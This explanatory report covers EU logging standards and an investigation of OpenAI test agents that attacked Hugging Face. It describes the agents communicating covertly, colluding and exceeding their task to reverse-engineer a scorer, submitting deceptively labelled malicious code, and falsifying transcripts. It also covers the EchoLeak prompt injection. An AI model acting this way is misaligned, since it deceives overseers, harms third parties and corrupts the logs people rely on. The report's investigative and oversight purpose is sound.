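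Companies are also still waiting for the technical standards that would turn Article 12 into detailed requirements. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write one on logging. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May with a warning that it was not yet a European standard. It groups the events to log by purpose, such as analysing hazards or detecting substantial modifications, and has sections on storage, log protection and privacy.

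The draft relies on a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to describe logged events in a common way. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. Neither was final when he wrote in June, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave June 2027 as the planned date for publishing the international standard in Europe, less than six months before the first logging duties begin.

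## What have investigators learned from agents' logs?

Investigators usually want to know an agent's reasons, though European law does not require a log to show them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they trust them.

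The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

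### The material

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full reasoning text. They needed both sources. The messages were terse strings of capitals and abbreviations, and the investigators could seldom interpret one without reading in the transcripts what its author had been doing.

Combining the sources also helped the investigators work out which agents had influenced others. One agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and another did the same about five hours later. The second agent's reasoning treated the mailbox as a new idea, so the investigators think it invented the mailbox independently, although the messages alone would suggest that it copied the first agent. There is much better evidence of copying by a later agent, which inspected another agent's mailbox seven minutes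 after it appeared and wrote that it would adopt the convention.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To see how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find which agents wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could identify who wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then searched for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

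When the investigators repeated their check, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That figure is slightly too confident, because one failure in 100 is compatible with about 5% missing. Parts of many transcripts were lost, so they estimate that the transcripts record a little over 90% of the activity itself.

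### Reading more than anyone can read

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had only one million, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 36 working years to finish them. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading.

The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents, deceiving people or trying to alert someone. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed the relevant entries, explained their context and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote reports. The investigators also read selected passages themselves and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free.

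Some of the investigators' findings come from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. Samples of this size can show that a behaviour is common, but even a sample of 30 has about a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts. To find rare behaviour, such as an agent trying to warn people, the investigators had to search the full set.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Early accounts of the Hugging Face incident described a theft of test solutions. The Decoder's July news article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, gives this as the goal and reports that Hugging Face's own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A victim's records can show what an intruder did, but they don't include its reasoning.

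Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. The sequence of events supports this. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They hoped that records of earlier test runs, stored on Hugging Face, would show how the scorer made its decisions.

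The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
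| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels are limited evidence of the agents' motives. At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the counts cannot show which motive mattered more. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. These categories also overlap, since an agent might want a record of another attempt to learn about the scorer. The investigators had no time to check the labels closely, and agents that joined at other times may have had different motives.

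The sequence of events is the better evidence because it depends less on how a language model sorted the agents' sentences. But it may still make the agents' motives seem too definite. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

The transcripts were more conclusive about whether the agents misunderstood their task. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task's scope, and the investigators found none that had decided it was part of the task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting people, and none did.

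### What a score leaves out

The agents were wrong about how the test was scored. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag it had worked out without breaking in. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have counted that as a successful hack.

The impossible tasks also distort the scores. If 30–40% of targets cannot be broken in the intended way, an honest agent can score at most 60–70%. A higher score would suggest cheating, but a score of 50% could come from an excellent honest agent or a mediocre one that cheated on half its passes. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to read the logs to see how the agents obtained their flags. The investigators did not closely examine the agents' final submissions, so we don't know how many passes in this test were false.

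Other evaluations have the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the checks on its code.

Reading logs costs far more than computing a score. Computing for the inquiry cost about $300 per transcript, although that includes repeated searches and work on the message board. An evaluator could start with a random sample of passes. If one pass in twenty is a cheat, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the reader still has to recognise it.

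Someone also has to read the log in time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

### When an agent can change its own log

Agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts in places, though every case that Wijk and colleagues found was small and easy to spot.

A figure like this is a minimum for any log that an agent can influence. Investigators find clumsy falsifications more easily than careful ones, so a low count may mean that the agents seldom tampered or that they hid it well. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had learned to hide their tampering completely, there should also be cases where they hid it only partly, and they saw none. This argument is sensible if agents improve gradually and leave their failures in the log, but it cannot exclude a sudden improvement or tampering in the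 missing parts of the transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified passages, and the investigators found them only after a follow-up, on their third visit.

In the cases investigators saw, agents wanted to alter their records to fool an imagined scorer, not people. An agent has a reason to alter its log once it expects to be judged by it, so logs are most at risk where they are used to decide whether an agent passes or fails. Hash chains do not solve this, because they protect false entries as well as true ones.

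One outside record, Hugging Face's account of when it shut the agents out, matches the transcripts. The message board was a less independent check, because agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators saw only failed attempts to change the messages, so they think it unlikely that agents succeeded, but their transcripts stop on 13 July.

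Investigators searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning text and found none. They aren't sure why, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read that text too. In this incident, agents may therefore have been less likely to falsify their reasoning text than the record of their actions. The reasoning text could still leave out causes of their decisions, as chains of thought often do.

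### How far to trust the inquiry

The investigators had seven agreed questions and a fixed period, 26 June to 13 July. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was also out of scope.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so, but readers can't verify this. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some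 editing decisions.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated those from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they hid a known time and estimated it from neighbouring known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, which makes this an easy test, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Errors of that size would not change the order of events within one transcript, but they could reverse the order in which two agents had the same idea.

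The greatest weakness is the reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol. One copy overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Results also depended on how strictly the model interpreted a question. Under loose criteria, an estimated 50% or so of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts or the scorer. A narrower search that covered only transcripts found at least 20%.

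GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first copy of the model to analyse this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the act was, since other agents had approved it. The electricity-grid explainers similarly justified wrong actions, but here the model analysing the logs was the same as some of the attackers. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but say they might have missed it.

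They had no practical alternative to using AI, given the volume of text and the time available. People could have usefully checked the model's labels by labeling a random sample of passages without seeing those labels, then measuring how often the two sets agreed. A second model from another developer could have done the same on a larger sample.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to decide what information an investigation needs. They adapt it from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into three groups:

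- **System factors** are present wherever the agent runs. They include its training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular task, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well or to carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

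Investigators need the agent's inputs and the state of its tools to find contextual factors, and its reasoning and actions to find cognitive errors. To find system factors, they also need training details and a history of changes to the system.

The framework separates the stronger parts of the Hugging Face explanation from the weaker ones:

| Cause | In the Hugging Face incident | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
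| Context | Impossible tasks, and a shared store where agents could leave messages | Transcripts, messages and estimates of how many tasks were impossible |
| Error of understanding | The belief that a scorer would read the transcripts | Reasoning text, compared with how OpenAI's scorer worked |
| Error of decision | Joining an attack that agents recognised as outside the task | Reasoning text and actions |
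| System | Training to cooperate with other agents, which may have contributed | A suggestion from one OpenAI researcher |

For the second row, investigators could see from the transcripts what the agents believed about the scorer, but they needed information about the real scorer to show that the belief was false.

Ezell and colleagues also apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public accounts do not show whether the assistant mistook the instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second an error of decision, and fixing one might not fix the other. The assistant's reasoning text could help distinguish them, but it was not public.

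Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation begins. They note that Anthropic's default retention period was 30 days in 2025, and that some approved customers could arrange for no storage.

### What only a rerun could answer

The investigators could establish from the logs how the attack spread and what the agents wrote about it, but not which circumstances changed what the agents did. For example, one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent decided not to send the email. The log records this exchange, but only a replay without the objection could show whether the objection changed the decision.

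Comparing agents within the logs could have answered some of these questions, but the investigators had transcripts only from agents that used the board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat far more often than agents with solvable ones, that would be good evidence that impossible tasks contributed. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents that started looking usually had impossible tasks, but they don't report how often agents in either group did so.

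METR had asked for more access in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also called for complete transcripts or reconstructed environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. It estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so its case doesn't rest on Hugging Face alone.

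The August inquiry fell well short of this. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but it made up only about 5% of the attackers, and results from it might not have applied to the research model.

With access to the research model, investigators could have started copies of it from the moment when an agent first read the board, changing one thing at a time. They could have told some copies that the scorer checked only the flag, given others a solvable task, and shown others a board where nobody had joined the attack. Ezell and colleagues point out that the software environment would also have to match. The test would also need a sealed imitation of Hugging Face, and an agent that recognised the imitation might behave differently. Rerunning all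 1,200 agents together would reveal less about the original events, because small early differences could lead the group to act differently.

Reruns would still not show where a tendency came from. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the company had full access to the model and its training, yet could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial might have caused the problem together. To test such an explanation, developers would have to retrain the model without some of the changes or data. METR suggests such experiments for the most thorough investigations.

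The origin and limits of the Hugging Face agents' behaviour are still unknown, and the end of the attack is only partly explained. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, but could not identify it. They also don't know whether the agents would otherwise have found what they were looking for.
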